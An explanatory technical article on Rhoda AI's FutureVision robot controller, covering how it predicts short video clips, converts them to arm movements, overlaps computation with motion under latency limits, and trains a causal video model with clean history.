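# How Rhoda AI's FutureVision controls robots by predicting video

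## What FutureVision is and the problem it was built to solve

FutureVision is a robot control system that Rhoda AI, a company in Palo Alto, California, unveiled on March 10, 2026. It controls a robot by predicting video, an approach Rhoda called video-predictive control in its launch announcement. A large model, which Rhoda first trains on hundreds of millions of internet videos, generates a short clip of what the robot's cameras should show next if the task goes well. A second, smaller model turns that clip into movements. The robot makes those movements, its cameras capture the real scene again, and the cycle repeats several times a second.

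Rhoda had worked out of public view for 18 months before the launch, and it announced a $450 million funding round the same day. Rhoda is the seventh company for Jagdeep Singh, its co-founder and chief executive, according to a launch-day interview by Mayfield, one of Rhoda's investors. Eric Ryan Chan, the chief science officer, is a Stanford computer vision researcher who had worked at World Labs, a startup that builds models of three-dimensional spaces. The announcement also lists Gordon Wetzstein, a professor who heads Stanford's Computational Imaging Lab, among the leaders, but doesn't give his job title. Another co-founder, Andrew Wooten, explained the company's reasoning at length to John Koetsier in *Rhoda AI*, a podcast interview after the launch.

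FutureVision is the product name for the foundation model that Rhoda describes as the "intelligence layer" of its robots. A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. FutureVision runs Rhoda's own systems today, and the company expects to license it to other robot makers over time. Its underlying design is the Direct Video-Action model, or DVA, which is the name used in Rhoda AI's only technical post, *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners* (2026). In practice, explaining how FutureVision works means explaining the DVA.

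Both names refer to software, not to a robot. In the public demonstrations, the software ran on off-the-shelf hardware, which Wooten described as an industrial arm with seven degrees of freedom (seven independent ways to move). Roboticists call a particular type of robot body, with its joints, grippers and cameras, an embodiment. Commands for one embodiment are generally useless on another because the joints differ. But a video of a cup rising from a table looks much the same whichever arm lifts it, and Rhoda's design relies heavily on this difference between commands and video.

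### Fixed paths and learned policies

Most robots that do useful work in factories follow a fixed path. An engineer programs a series of positions, and the arm repeats them all day, faster and more precisely than a person could. Wooten gave the machines of Fanuc and KUKA, two makers of industrial robots, as examples, and said pre-programmed machines are really the only robots that factories use at scale. A fixed path works very well for picking up cups if a fixture holds every cup in exactly the same spot, but if a cup is five centimetres to the left, the gripper misses it.

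A more flexible robot needs a policy, a program that selects the robot's next movements based on its current sensor readings. The input is typically a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the cup", and the output is often a short run of commands called an action chunk. *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, an overview of the field by an NVIDIA researcher, represents this as a policy π that takes the observation oₜ and the instruction lₜ at time t and returns the k actions aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁. Each action may set the joints, shift the hand slightly, or open or close the gripper.

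Engineers rarely write such a program by hand. They train it on examples, usually collected through teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records. IBTimes UK's *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC* (2026) describes an $89,000 humanoid that Faraday Future showed in Brooklyn Bridge Park in October. A human operator controlled it remotely as it interacted with visitors, and its developers collected data for future applications.

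Each moment of a training recording pairs the camera images with the operator's commands. Training adjusts the policy until it outputs roughly those commands when given those images. With enough recordings of cups in different places, the policy can often reach a cup in a place that isn't in any recording. How far the policy can generalize depends on how varied the recordings are, and collecting varied recordings is slow because each hour of data takes an hour of both a person's and a robot's time. DROID, which NVIDIA lists as a large dataset, holds somewhat more than 50,000 demonstrations, all from one model of robot arm.

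Singh described the result to Mayfield as a problem of distribution shift. Laboratory conditions are narrow and controlled, while workplaces vary far more, so a policy needs to generalize. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, an outside review of robot capabilities in 2026, supports this premise. It found that robots that navigate are already used commercially to deliver food and move goods around warehouses, while most tasks that involve handling or assembling objects remain largely in the lab. The exceptions are mostly simple tasks in controlled environments.

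Rhoda aims at jobs in manufacturing and logistics that lie a little beyond those exceptions. Singh called them relatively well defined, but too variable for conventional programmed robots. Rhoda also has commercial reasons to target these jobs. Wooten put the cost of staffing a single workstation over three shifts at more than $200,000 a year, far more than a household would pay for a robot. Factories also already employ maintenance crews who can look after a machine that breaks down.

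### What language models bring to a robot

By 2025 the dominant answer to the shortage of robot data was the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers start with a vision-language model, which is pretrained on images and text, then train it further on robot data so that it outputs actions. The original model can name the objects in a picture, answer questions about them and list the steps of a task. The VLA inherits this knowledge, so it can tell a cup from a bowl, treat "mug" as another word for cup, and work out that a request for coffee involves one. But it has to learn physical skills, such as closing a gripper round a wet handle, mostly from the robot data.

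Wooten's criticism starts from how developers trained other successful AI models. They pretrained them on an internet-sized collection of data, then post-trained them on a small, specific one. In Wooten's account of ChatGPT, OpenAI used roughly the whole internet's text for the first stage and about 10,000 example questions and answers for the second. Robotics has no equivalent of the first stage, because people don't upload joint commands to the web as they do text. A VLA relies on pretraining from language instead. The policy may therefore recognise a bottle but fail to pick it up, since it learns how to pick things up only from the robot data.

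According to Wooten, VLA developers responded by collecting more of that data, and one group announced 700,000 hours. This began to work for very specific tasks, but without the reliability needed in production. Wooten treats reliability as a special case of generalization, arguing that a robot that succeeds every time must handle every variation it encounters. This is reasonable for failures caused by unfamiliar situations, such as a cup in an unexpected place, but it applies less well to failures unrelated to novelty, such as a worn actuator.

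Wooten went further and claimed that VLAs get no physical reasoning from pretraining. That is probably too strong, because NVIDIA's definition of a vision-language model includes training on video paired with text, which can provide some information about motion. Sources outside Rhoda support the milder claim that VLAs get little. Yilun Du, whose team at Harvard also builds robot policies from video and so has a stake in the approach, said in the Harvard Gazette's *New kind of AI model gives robots a visual imagination* that language "contains little direct information about how the physical world behaves." NVIDIA, which develops both VLAs and video-based policies, describes a persistent "grounding gap" between what a model can do with language and what it can reliably do in the physical world.

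VLA developers have worked on this weakness. Some mix image-and-text tasks into the robot training so that the model keeps its earlier abilities. Others protect the pretrained part of the model from changes during robot training, which improved both task performance and instruction following in the research NVIDIA cites. The advantages of video pretraining are also still hypotheses. NVIDIA's overview presents them that way because clean matched comparisons are lacking, and its author expects a hybrid of the VLA and video approaches to win.

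According to Wooten, Rhoda's alternative came from Chan's doctoral research on three-dimensional scenes. Other researchers in that field either simulated their training data or captured it with special cameras, and neither source gave enough scale or variety. Chan found a way to train on ordinary images, which exist in nearly unlimited supply. The robotics equivalent is to train on ordinary video, which shows things falling, spilling, bending and being picked up. But a clip of a person lifting a cup doesn't contain the motor commands that a seven-jointed industrial arm would need to do the same, so a policy that learns from such clips also needs a way to turn images into movements.

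### From a predicted clip to a movement

Many current video models generate clips by denoising. During training, developers add random noise to a real clip and adjust the model until it can estimate what the noise has covered up. To produce a new clip, the model starts from pure noise, which looks like television static, and removes it over several steps until a clear clip remains. With no other input, the result could be any plausible clip, so developers also give the model recent camera frames, a text description or other input to narrow the outcome.

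In the cup example, the recent frames show the arm, the table and the cup. The model then turns noise into about a second of video in which the gripper moves to the cup and closes around it. Wooten said that Rhoda can also condition its videos on text, so an instruction to move left and pick up a tennis ball influences the clip. For longer conversations with a human operator, the company would probably add a separate language model above the video model to break requests into short instructions like this.

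The clip shows what should happen, and an inverse dynamics model supplies the commands. A forward dynamics model predicts the result of a movement, whereas an inverse dynamics model takes an observation oₜ and a later one oₜ₊ₖ and infers the actions that would most plausibly lead from the first to the second. For example, in one frame of the cup clip, the open gripper is five centimetres short of the cup. A fraction of a second later, it has reached the cup and is half closed. Someone familiar with the arm could work out roughly what the joints did in between without knowing what a cup is for.

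This division lets each model learn from the data that suits it. The video model has the harder task of predicting what should happen next, and it can learn from footage of anybody doing anything. The inverse dynamics model handles a single robot body and needs recordings from that robot, which are scarce. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a research paper on a similar system, treats translating frames into actions as the central technical challenge. The paper's goal is a translator that learns from little data, ideally data the robot gathers in undirected play. A drawback of the split is that errors in the predicted video carry over to the arm. If the predicted gripper closes beside the cup, an accurate translator will make the real gripper do the same.

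Others had tried this before Rhoda. Researchers call policies world action models, or WAMs, when they start from a pretrained video or world model and learn to predict both future scenes and actions. NVIDIA traces essentially the same proposal to a 2023 system called UniPi. Recent examples include NVIDIA's DreamZero and LingBot-VA from the Chinese company Ant Group. Some WAMs output video and actions together from one model, whereas LingBot-VA and the DVA generate the future frames first and derive the actions from them. Wooten said it took Rhoda a year and a half to build a video model fast enough and physically accurate enough to steer a robot in real time.

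### What Rhoda has disclosed

The public record on FutureVision consists of the technical post, the launch announcement, several interviews and some demonstration videos. The most relevant interviews are Wooten's and the RoboPapers podcast episode *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners*, with Chan and two colleagues, Tongzhou Mu and Changan Chen. Press coverage adds little independent evidence. For example, The Robot Report's *Rhoda AI exits stealth with $450M to train robots from video* (2026) follows the announcement closely and attributes its main performance claims to the company, including that a new task often needs as little as ten hours of teleoperation data.

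Rhoda has not published its code, its training dataset, the size of its models or a table of success rates. The amount of video is known only approximately, as hundreds of millions of videos according to the announcement and hundreds of years of footage according to RoboPapers. If both figures describe the same collection, the average video lasts roughly between several seconds and a couple of minutes, but neither figure indicates how much of the footage shows hands or tools at work. The announcement reports that the system completed a component-processing job in a factory evaluation in under two minutes per cycle without human intervention, but it does not give the number of attempts or failures. Outsiders cannot reproduce the system from this material, and the closest available check on its design is other groups' measurements of policies of the same family.

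News since the summer of 2026 has been about hardware. Wooten had told Koetsier that Rhoda was building its own robot, a humanoid upper body on wheels, because the humanoids on the market fell short on reliability, safety certification and the weight they could carry. In early September, Rhoda had still not officially announced the robot, according to Automated (2026), the newsletter of a North American automation trade association. Singh told the newsletter that Rhoda deliberately holds back anything that is not ready, and that it could be the first company to deploy an autonomous robot capable of manipulation at scale. It is hard to judge how near that is, because the March announcement credited the technology with "autonomous operation in production environments", whereas Wooten, speaking later, described the work up to then as proofs of concept and said that Rhoda planned to ship its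 model into production, on a partner's hardware, before the end of the year.

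## The control loop, and how it keeps up with a moving robot

FutureVision picks up a cup in several short cycles of predicting, moving and looking again. Each prediction uses recent camera frames, joint positions from the arm's sensors, and any instruction from the operator. If the gripper is ten centimetres from the cup, one predicted video clip might show it moving about halfway there. After the arm makes that movement, the next clip starts from the positions of the gripper and cup in the latest camera frames. Rhoda AI's launch announcement gives the length of a cycle only as a few hundred milliseconds.

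### One policy from two models

In its technical post, Rhoda writes the policy as a combination of two probabilities:

p(actions | history) = ∫ p(video | history) p(actions | history, video) d(video)

"History" means the frames, joint positions and instruction the system has received so far. The left side is the probability of each possible set of movements given that history, which any policy has to supply. The video model supplies p(video | history), the probability of each clip that could come next. The inverse dynamics model supplies p(actions | history, video), the probability of particular movements if that clip is what happens. The integral sums over all possible clips.

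No computer could go through every possible clip, so the system draws one at random from the video model, then draws movements that fit it. If both models are accurate, movements chosen this way have exactly the probabilities on the left side. Drawing a single clip also avoids averaging different grips. If half the training recordings show a gripper taking the cup by the handle and half by the rim, the average would send the gripper somewhere in between, where it might hold nothing. A single clip shows one grip or the other. But the next cycle might draw the other grip, which causes trouble once the arm is moving.

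The equation is the standard rule for introducing an extra variable into a probability. It holds for any policy, so it isn't evidence that predicting video helps. It is useful because developers can train the two factors on different data. *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) had already divided the problem this way in UniPi. Its video generator took one camera image and a written goal, produced a sparse series of frames leading to the goal, and then filled in the frames between them. A small inverse dynamics model, trained separately, recovered the actions.

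Du and colleagues tested UniPi in simulation, on tasks where an arm had to paint a block by putting it in a bowl and then place it in a given position relative to another block. UniPi completed 46% of instructions that were not in its training data, while the best of four alternative methods completed just under 10%. It ran open loop, generating a whole plan and then executing the actions one after another without looking again. The paper also describes a closed-loop version that makes a new plan after every action, but all the experiments ran open loop "for computational efficiency". This probably saved a lot of time. Wooten told Koetsier that most video models take about 30 seconds to generate a video, and at that speed a reach of ten actions would take five minutes if each needed a new plan.

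An open-loop plan works as long as the real scene matches the video. The blocks in UniPi's tests stay still until the arm moves them, but in a warehouse a cup can roll, or a gripper can close one centimetre short. An open-loop arm would still go through the planned lift, carry and release with an empty gripper. In a closed loop, the next camera frames show the cup still on the table, and the video model can generate a second attempt from there.

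Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, the paper on version 2.0 of LingBot-VA, build this loop into the equation. They divide the future into short stretches and give each one its own pair of factors:

p(zₜ₊₁ | z₀…zₜ, a₀…aₜ₋₁) × p(aₜ | z₀…zₜ₊₁, a₀…aₜ₋₁)

Here z is a compressed video frame and a is the block of actions between two frames. The first factor predicts the next frame from all earlier frames and actions, and the second infers the actions that lead to it. As the robot works, real frames replace predicted ones in the history, so a mistake in one prediction doesn't have to carry over into the next.

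FutureVision can also run without this correction. Wooten said that Rhoda can feed a predicted clip back into the model as though it were real footage, to predict as much as 30 seconds ahead. This might help to compare different ways of assembling something. Wooten thought that, for ordinary movements, guessing what a human operator would do that far ahead was probably not useful.

### Moving while the model computes the next clip

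In the simplest closed loop, the arm finishes a clip, waits for the next one, then moves again. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025), from Physical Intelligence, a company that develops VLAs, describes two drawbacks of these pauses. They slow the robot down, and they make the arm halt several times a second, unlike the continuous operator movements in the policy's training data.

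Rhoda's solution is Leapfrog Inference, in which the arm executes the last prediction while the video model computes the next. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026), a study of the computing that robot policies need, describes this overlap as the usual way deployed systems hide the delay.

But by the time a new clip arrives, the arm has moved, and the clip may not suit what the arm is now doing. Black and colleagues give an example in which the old plan takes the arm over an obstacle and the new plan takes it underneath. The new plan arrives seven control steps after the model began computing it. Switching to it immediately would make the arm accelerate violently, and averaging the two plans would send the arm towards the obstacle. The same can happen with the cup if the arm is halfway to the handle when a clip arrives in which it reaches for the rim.

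Leapfrog Inference reduces this risk by giving the video model the movement that the arm is already committed to, along with the camera frames, so that each prediction continues from that movement. If the arm is on its way to the handle, the model is much less likely to predict a grip on the rim, although the predicted movement can still change later in the clip.

### How long a clip has to last

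Overlapping works only if each clip lasts until its replacement arrives. Suppose the cameras capture a frame at time 0, and the resulting clip covers the period from 0 to H. The movements reach the arm after a delay L. The first part of the clip, of length L, is then already in the past, so the arm skips it and joins the clip partway through. The system begins a new clip every P milliseconds, so the second clip starts at time P and arrives at P + L. Until then, the arm has only the first clip to follow. Therefore:

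H ≥ L + P

L includes more than the video model's computing time. *Long-WAM* (2026), which describes a world action model that runs on hardware at the robot, also counts the time that data spends in transfer and in queues. The robot's controller can add a little more, because it accepts new commands only at fixed intervals. *FASTER* (2026), a paper on quicker VLAs, notes that a result that is ready between two of these times has to wait for the next one. If the controller works in steps of 20 milliseconds, a clip that takes 205 milliseconds is usable after 220.

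Wooten put the length of a prediction at about half a second, so H is roughly 500 milliseconds. Rhoda has not published the computing time, but 200 milliseconds would fit a cycle of a few hundred milliseconds. If the model starts each clip as soon as it finishes the previous one, L and P are both 200 milliseconds, and a clip must last at least 400 milliseconds. The arm follows the first clip from its 200-millisecond mark to its 400-millisecond mark, then switches to the second clip, which leaves the last 100 milliseconds of the first in reserve.

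If the video model runs in a remote data centre and the network adds 100 milliseconds, L rises to 300. P can stay at 200 because the server can compute the next clip while the last one is in transit. The clip then has to last 500 milliseconds, which leaves no slack. If the server waited for each clip to arrive before starting the next, P would also be 300, and the clip would have to last 600 milliseconds.

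Wooten also said the video model runs "twice as fast as real time". At that speed, a half-second clip takes 250 milliseconds to generate. The table compares this with the assumed 200 milliseconds.

| Computing time | Network delay | L | P | Clip length needed | Slack in a 500 ms clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | none | 200 ms | 200 ms | 400 ms | 100 ms |
| 200 ms | 100 ms | 300 ms | 200 ms | 500 ms | none |
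| 250 ms (twice real time) | none | 250 ms | 250 ms | 500 ms | none |
| 250 ms (twice real time) | 100 ms | 350 ms | 250 ms | 600 ms | 100 ms too short |

The result for twice real time holds for a clip of any length. At that speed, computing takes half of H, so L and P are each at least half of H and together use up all of it. The arrangement therefore can't work at any slower speed, and it works at twice real time only if nothing else causes a delay. To allow for 100 milliseconds of network delay, the model would have to generate a half-second clip at two and a half times real time.

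Wooten's figures, then, don't quite fit together if taken literally. But they are round figures from a conversation, and Rhoda may start the clip later. Since the video model receives the movement under way, it could generate a clip that begins when the arm will need it, instead of at the last camera frame. The arm then wouldn't have to skip any of the clip, which would only have to last until the next one arrived, so the condition would become H ≥ P. With 250 milliseconds of computing, half of each clip would be left over, even over a network. But the clip's first frame would be a guess about a moment that no camera had captured yet.

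Starting later doesn't make the camera frames fresher, either. With L at 300 milliseconds and P at 200, the arm always acts on images between 300 and 500 milliseconds old. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) describes a similar case for VLAs. A policy predicts 12 actions at a time, and the robot normally executes the first eight. With a delay of four steps, the first four actions are out of date when they arrive, so the robot executes the fifth to the twelfth. The last four are predicted furthest ahead, and without the delay the robot would have discarded them in favour of a newer prediction.

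The delay matters most when something unexpected happens. If someone knocks the cup just after the cameras capture a frame, the next frame comes P later and its clip another L after that. So the arm can take up to L + P to react, or half a second in the example with network delay. On a conveyor moving at 20 centimetres a second, the cup travels 10 centimetres in that time. A video model can allow for the conveyor's steady motion, which recent frames show, but it can't anticipate the knock. Sending commands more often doesn't make the arm react sooner, because every command from a clip is based on the same old images. *Beyond LLM Serving* gives 30 commands a second as a typical requirement for work that involves a lot of contact, and a half-second clip could supply 15 of them.

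LingBot-VA 2.0, by Zhang and colleagues, also predicts while the robot moves. A simple version of this can drift from the real scene, because each prediction builds on earlier imagined frames that may already be wrong. To try to reduce this drift, the model uses the latest real frame and the actions under way to estimate the robot's likely situation, then starts the next prediction from there, a method they call Foresight Reasoning. The model still can't react to anything that happens after that frame.

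### Evidence on keeping predictions consistent

VLA developers face the same delay. Real-time chunking, a method by Black, Galliker and Levine, treats a new run of actions like a picture with missing parts. It freezes the actions that the robot will certainly have executed by the time the new run is ready, and the model fills in the rest. Later actions from the old run still influence the result, but their influence decreases the further ahead they are.

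Their timing rule is d ≤ s ≤ H − d, where d is the delay and s is the number of steps between the starts of successive calls to the model. The right-hand inequality is the condition H ≥ L + P in other symbols. The left-hand inequality means that each call finishes before the next begins.

The researchers tested real-time chunking on six two-armed tasks, such as lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding shirts. Each run of actions lasted one second, and the initial delay was about 120 milliseconds. They then added 100 or 200 milliseconds to imitate a larger model or a distant cloud server. Real-time chunking lost no performance even at the longest delay, whereas a robot that stopped and waited became steadily slower. Averaging old and new actions made the arms oscillate so much that they triggered the robot's protective stop. Real-time chunking also finished tasks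 sooner than stop-and-wait even with the pauses left out of the timing, so the smoother movement seems to have prevented mistakes. But at the longest delay, about 320 milliseconds, the rule requires only 640 milliseconds of actions, so the policy's one-second runs were long enough, while a half-second clip would have been too short.

Filling in the missing actions takes extra computation, which raised the model's own delay from 76 to 97 milliseconds. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) removed this extra computation in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*. They simulate the delay during training and give the model the committed actions as an input, so it learns to continue from them. On box building and espresso making, this version matched the original in success and speed. Among VLA methods, it is probably the closest to Leapfrog Inference. The main difference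 is that in Rhoda's system, both the predicted video and the movements have to continue from what the arm is doing.

A test on a world action model, which is closer to Rhoda's system, supports training the model this way. In *World Action Models in Real Time*, Cai, Liu and Rong (2026) used a two-armed robot and predictions that each covered 2.4 seconds, with a typical delay of 0.8 seconds. They scored each method out of 100 for the parts of a task it completed and averaged the scores over five trials.

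| What happens when a new prediction arrives | Picking objects from a conveyor | Fitting a block into a slot | Putting food in a microwave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot has waited for it | 20 | 72.5 | 96 |
| Robot switches to it at once | 20 | 40 | 44 |
| Controller averages old and new actions | 40 | 37.5 | 80 |
| Model blends in old actions while denoising | 80 | 27.5 | 80 |
| Model has learned to continue from committed actions | 96 | 70 | 96 |

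With only five trials, the difference between 70 and 72.5 is not meaningful, but the difference between 20 and 96 on the conveyor is unlikely to be due to chance. Waiting worked well when only the robot moved, but it was slow. The microwave task took 85 seconds, compared with 69 for the method in the last row. Blending made the arm's motion smooth but imprecise, which mattered little on the conveyor but ruined the fit in the slot.

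Cai, Liu and Rong also tried the original form of real-time chunking, and it scored only 30 on the conveyor. That does not fit well with Physical Intelligence's results, but the delay here was much longer, and the method's extra computation lengthened it further. On this robot, the method also failed to keep the first actions of a new prediction close to the committed ones.

*Long-WAM* is a partial counterexample, because its robot switches between predictions without blending them or conditioning on committed actions, relying instead on a short overlap between successive predictions. Cutting the overlap from 12 control steps to 8 reduced the disagreement between predictions about fourfold and the jerkiness nearly threefold. A shorter overlap leaves the model less time to compute the next prediction, so the system encodes camera frames as they arrive. Rhoda also saves time by reusing stored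 context from earlier cycles. A fast enough system may need less blending or conditioning to keep its predictions consistent.

Conditioning on the current movement also causes problems when that movement becomes a mistake. Cai, Liu and Rong give the example of an obstacle that suddenly appears in the arm's path, where the new prediction should differ sharply from the old one but the conditioning limits the change. None of the methods they tested could handle this. Leapfrog Inference presumably has the same weakness to some degree, and a factory would need a separate safety system that can stop the arm without waiting for a new clip.

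### Running the video model in the cloud or on site

According to Wooten, Rhoda can run the video model either in the cloud or at the edge, meaning on a computer at or near the robot. The low-level control that drives the joints should always run at the edge, because it has to issue many commands within a single clip and a network delay before each one would be too slow. Some delay is acceptable for the video model because each clip extends further ahead than the robot immediately needs. In Wooten's example, a clip that takes 100 milliseconds to reach the robot and be processed there still covers enough of the future to be useful.

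Physical Intelligence's tests with added delay show that a VLA can also tolerate delay, although Wooten called Rhoda's architecture "kind of unique" in this respect. Any policy that predicts far enough ahead can tolerate network delay, whether it predicts video or only actions.

A server in the same building is a compromise. Black, Galliker and Levine measured 10 to 20 milliseconds of delay over a local network. *Acting While Understanding* (2026), which describes a VLA with a similar arrangement, reports 10 to 15 milliseconds between a server with a data-centre graphics processor and the control loop on the robot. With a delay of 15 milliseconds instead of 100, the example with 200 milliseconds of computing needs a clip of 415 milliseconds, which leaves 85 in reserve. The robot doesn't have to carry the server, but the factory has to buy and maintain it.

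Some models are small enough for cheaper hardware. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), a VLA from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, takes 80 milliseconds to generate each sequence of actions on a single consumer graphics card. But it doesn't generate video, so its speed is little guide to what FutureVision needs. *AHA-WAM* (2026) keeps a video model outside the fast control loop, where it updates its plan slowly in the background while a separate action model responds to the scene. Compared with an earlier world action model, this cut the delay from 190 to 41 milliseconds and raised the control rate from about five cycles a second to 24. The video model could then run on slower or more distant hardware without delaying the arm.

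For any remote setup, the longest delays matter more than the average. Cai, Liu and Rong found that a prediction that arrives slightly early does little harm, but a late one can make the arm jump to a position that blending cannot correct. Real-time chunking guards against this by planning for the longest recent delay. In the example with 100 milliseconds of network delay and no slack, a clip that arrived 50 milliseconds late would leave the arm with nothing to follow for those 50 milliseconds.

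If the connection fails completely, the arm reaches the end of its last clip within half a second and has to stop. Most industrial arms can hold their position, which is acceptable when the cup is standing on a table but less so when the cup is on a moving conveyor or the arm is pouring from the cup.

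## How the video model is trained to predict what comes next

FutureVision's video model has a few hundred milliseconds to process a long sequence of camera frames and continue the scene from the last one. Most video generators are instead built to make clips for people to watch, so they can generate the beginning and end of a clip at the same time.

### Generating a clip all at once or in order

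A bidirectional video model denoises all the frames of a clip together. Each frame draws on information from every other frame, including later ones, through an operation called attention. In a clip of a gripper lifting a cup, the frame where the fingers close can depend on the frame where the cup is in the air, which helps keep the clip consistent. According to *MAGI-1* (2025), a paper on a different kind of video generator, OpenAI's Sora works this way.

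MAGI-1 is a causal video model, so what it generates depends only on what came earlier. The probability of a clip of n frames is then a product with one factor for each frame:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

In practice, each x is often a short block of frames. MAGI-1, for example, generates the 24 frames in each block together.

A robot's cameras only supply past frames, so a causal model matches the robot's situation. A bidirectional model could still control a robot if developers held the real frames fixed and let the model denoise the rest. But it would have to process the whole history again for every new camera frame, because each frame's internal representation depends on all the others. According to *Long-Context State-Space Video World Models* (Po, Nitzan and colleagues, 2025), which Rhoda's Gordon Wetzstein co-wrote, the computation needed to add a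 frame grows with the square of the history's length in a bidirectional model, but only in proportion to it in a causal one. Going from 100 to 200 frames of history therefore quadruples the computation for each new frame in a bidirectional model and doubles it in a causal one. The difference would matter much less with a history of only a few frames.

### Training from scratch, and Rhoda's claim to be first

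Most groups that want a causal video model convert a bidirectional one. They change the attention so that earlier frames can't attend to later ones, then continue training. The first version of LingBot-VA, which Ant Group's researchers described in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026), was made this way. *OpenWAM* (October 2026) converts Wan2.2-5B, a general-purpose video generator, the same way and continues its training on videos of robots and of people handling objects.

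Rhoda trains its model causally from scratch, and claims to be the first to do so for robot control. That claim is hard to sustain if taken broadly, because ByteDance had already pretrained a GPT-style model on video for robot control in *Unleashing Large-Scale Video Generative Pre-training for Visual Robot Manipulation* (2023). In its much larger successor, *GR-2*, Cheang, Chen and colleagues (2024) pretrained a model on 38 million video clips to predict later frames from an earlier frame and a description. After further training on robot recordings, the model controlled a real seven-jointed arm and completed 97.7% of attempts across 105 tabletop tasks in conditions like those in its training data.

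GR-2 outputs future images and actions together, unlike the DVA. *VideoWorld* (2025) is closer to the DVA because it combines next-frame prediction with a separate inverse dynamics model, but Rhoda classes it as open-loop control. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a model that NVIDIA pretrained to predict future video from past video. It is meant as a base for other developers to adapt rather than a finished policy.

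By Rhoda AI's narrower definition, a DVA's video model must also make the decisions, in a real-time closed loop. None of these earlier systems combines all of that with causal training from scratch on web video, so Rhoda was probably first by that definition. This is supported by a competing team, Zhang and colleagues, whose LingBot-VA 2.0 came out four months after Rhoda's post. They single out the DVA as closely aligned with their own approach and describe the other systems they review as adaptations of ready-made bidirectional generators.

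There is a good case for converting a bidirectional model instead of training a new one from scratch. *ABot-World-0* (2026), a paper on an interactive video model, gives the main reason. A converted model keeps the knowledge of appearance and motion that the bidirectional model has already acquired, while a model trained from scratch has to learn it again. Zhang and colleagues reply that conversion may erode this knowledge, especially when the conversion relies on scarce robot data.

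Evidence from outside robotics suggests that conversion can work well. In *Causal Self Forcing*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained fast causal generators with the help of slower "teacher" models, which score the clips that the fast model produces. The fast model scored 75.7 on WBench, a benchmark for interactive video models, with a causal teacher and 72.8 with a bidirectional one. This favours causal models, but both systems started from the bidirectional Wan2.2-5B, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model trained causally from the start would have done better still.

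### Clean or noisy history

To train a causal model by denoising, developers have to decide which frames to noise and which to score. Rhoda rejects two common answers.

One way to train the video model is to give it a long clean history and score its predictions for only the last few frames. With a 200-frame clip, the model might receive 196 clean frames and learn to predict the last four. This closely resembles what it will do on the robot, but the model has to process 200 frames to learn from four.

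Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *History-Guided Video Diffusion*, found signs that this waste makes generated videos worse. They trained one model with a random selection of frames as clean history, scoring it only on the rest, and another that had to denoise every frame. On a standard measure of the statistical distance between generated and real videos, where lower is better, the first model got 6.4 and the second got 4.3. They suspect that the difference comes from the unscored frames, and expect it to grow with longer videos.

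Their better model used Diffusion Forcing, the other method that Rhoda rejects. In *Diffusion Forcing*, Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues (2024) gave every frame its own random noise level and trained the model to denoise them all. Each frame is then both a prediction to score and part of the history for later frames, so the model learns from every frame. Training on noisy history also makes the model less dependent on every detail being right. A model trained only on clean, real history can go wrong when it continues from its own slightly faulty frames, because small errors build up until the video becomes incoherent.

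Rhoda's objection is that the robot's history consists of clean camera frames, which this training almost never provides. Suppose there are ten equally likely noise levels, one of which is no noise at all. The chance that a given frame is clean is 1 in 10, and the chance that all 200 frames of a history are clean is:

(1/10)²⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰

No amount of training would produce a completely clean history. A typical history would contain about 20 clean frames scattered among 180 noisy ones. Histories in real systems can be even noisier, because developers often favour high noise levels. Under one setting that Ou and colleagues cite, only about 2% of frames would get less than a tenth of the maximum noise.

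But a model doesn't need to have been trained on an exact combination of noise levels to handle it. *BAgger* (2025), a paper on reducing errors in long generated videos, treats clean history as a special case that Diffusion Forcing already covers. *Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising* (2026) instead considers the change from noisy history in training to clean history in use a mismatch. The harm from this change seems to depend mainly on the length of the history.

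Short clips show little sign of a problem. Song and colleagues' Diffusion Forcing model, which they ran with clean history, slightly outperformed a conventional video model, scoring 4.3 against 4.8 (lower is better). Ou and colleagues trained causal models on clips of about five seconds, and the model with clean history scored 69.4 on WBench, against 69.6 for the one with noisy history. In *ViDecide* (2026), which uses video models to solve planning problems, clean history was better in three of four settings, by 6.0 points on average.

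Po and colleagues tested a much longer history, and their result is the best support for Rhoda's position. Their model received 576 frames from a walk through a simulated maze, then had to predict the next 224. With standard Diffusion Forcing, the model learned to rely on neighbouring frames, which usually contain more useful information than distant ones even when they are noisy. The researchers then mixed in training examples in which a random number of opening frames stayed clean. This raised the predictions' similarity to the real frames from 25.3 to 28.2 decibels, roughly halving the squared error per pixel. The mazes were low-resolution and synthetic, and the model used a different architecture from a standard video generator, so the size of the gain may differ on video from a robot's cameras.

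### How Context Amortization works

Rhoda's own method, Context Amortization, combines clean history with a score for every frame. For a 200-frame clip of a gripper reaching for a cup, it works roughly as follows:

1. The 200 real frames serve as clean history.
2. At every position in the clip, the model also receives a noised version of the frame, which it has to restore.
3. An attention mask, which specifies what each frame can draw on, hides the future. The model restores frame 50 using clean frames 1 to 49. It has no access to the clean version of frame 50, which would give away the answer, or to anything later.
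4. The model makes all 200 predictions in one pass. Training then adjusts it to reduce the sum of their errors.

The name comes from accounting, where to amortize a cost is to spread it out. The method spreads the computation needed to process a long history over all the predictions that use part of it.

Rhoda has not published its loss function, the formula for the error that training reduces. A generic version for this kind of training, adapted from Ou and colleagues, is:

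yᵢ = (1 − tᵢ)xᵢ + tᵢεᵢ

Loss = average of Σᵢ λ(tᵢ) ‖v(yᵢ, tᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) − (εᵢ − xᵢ)‖²

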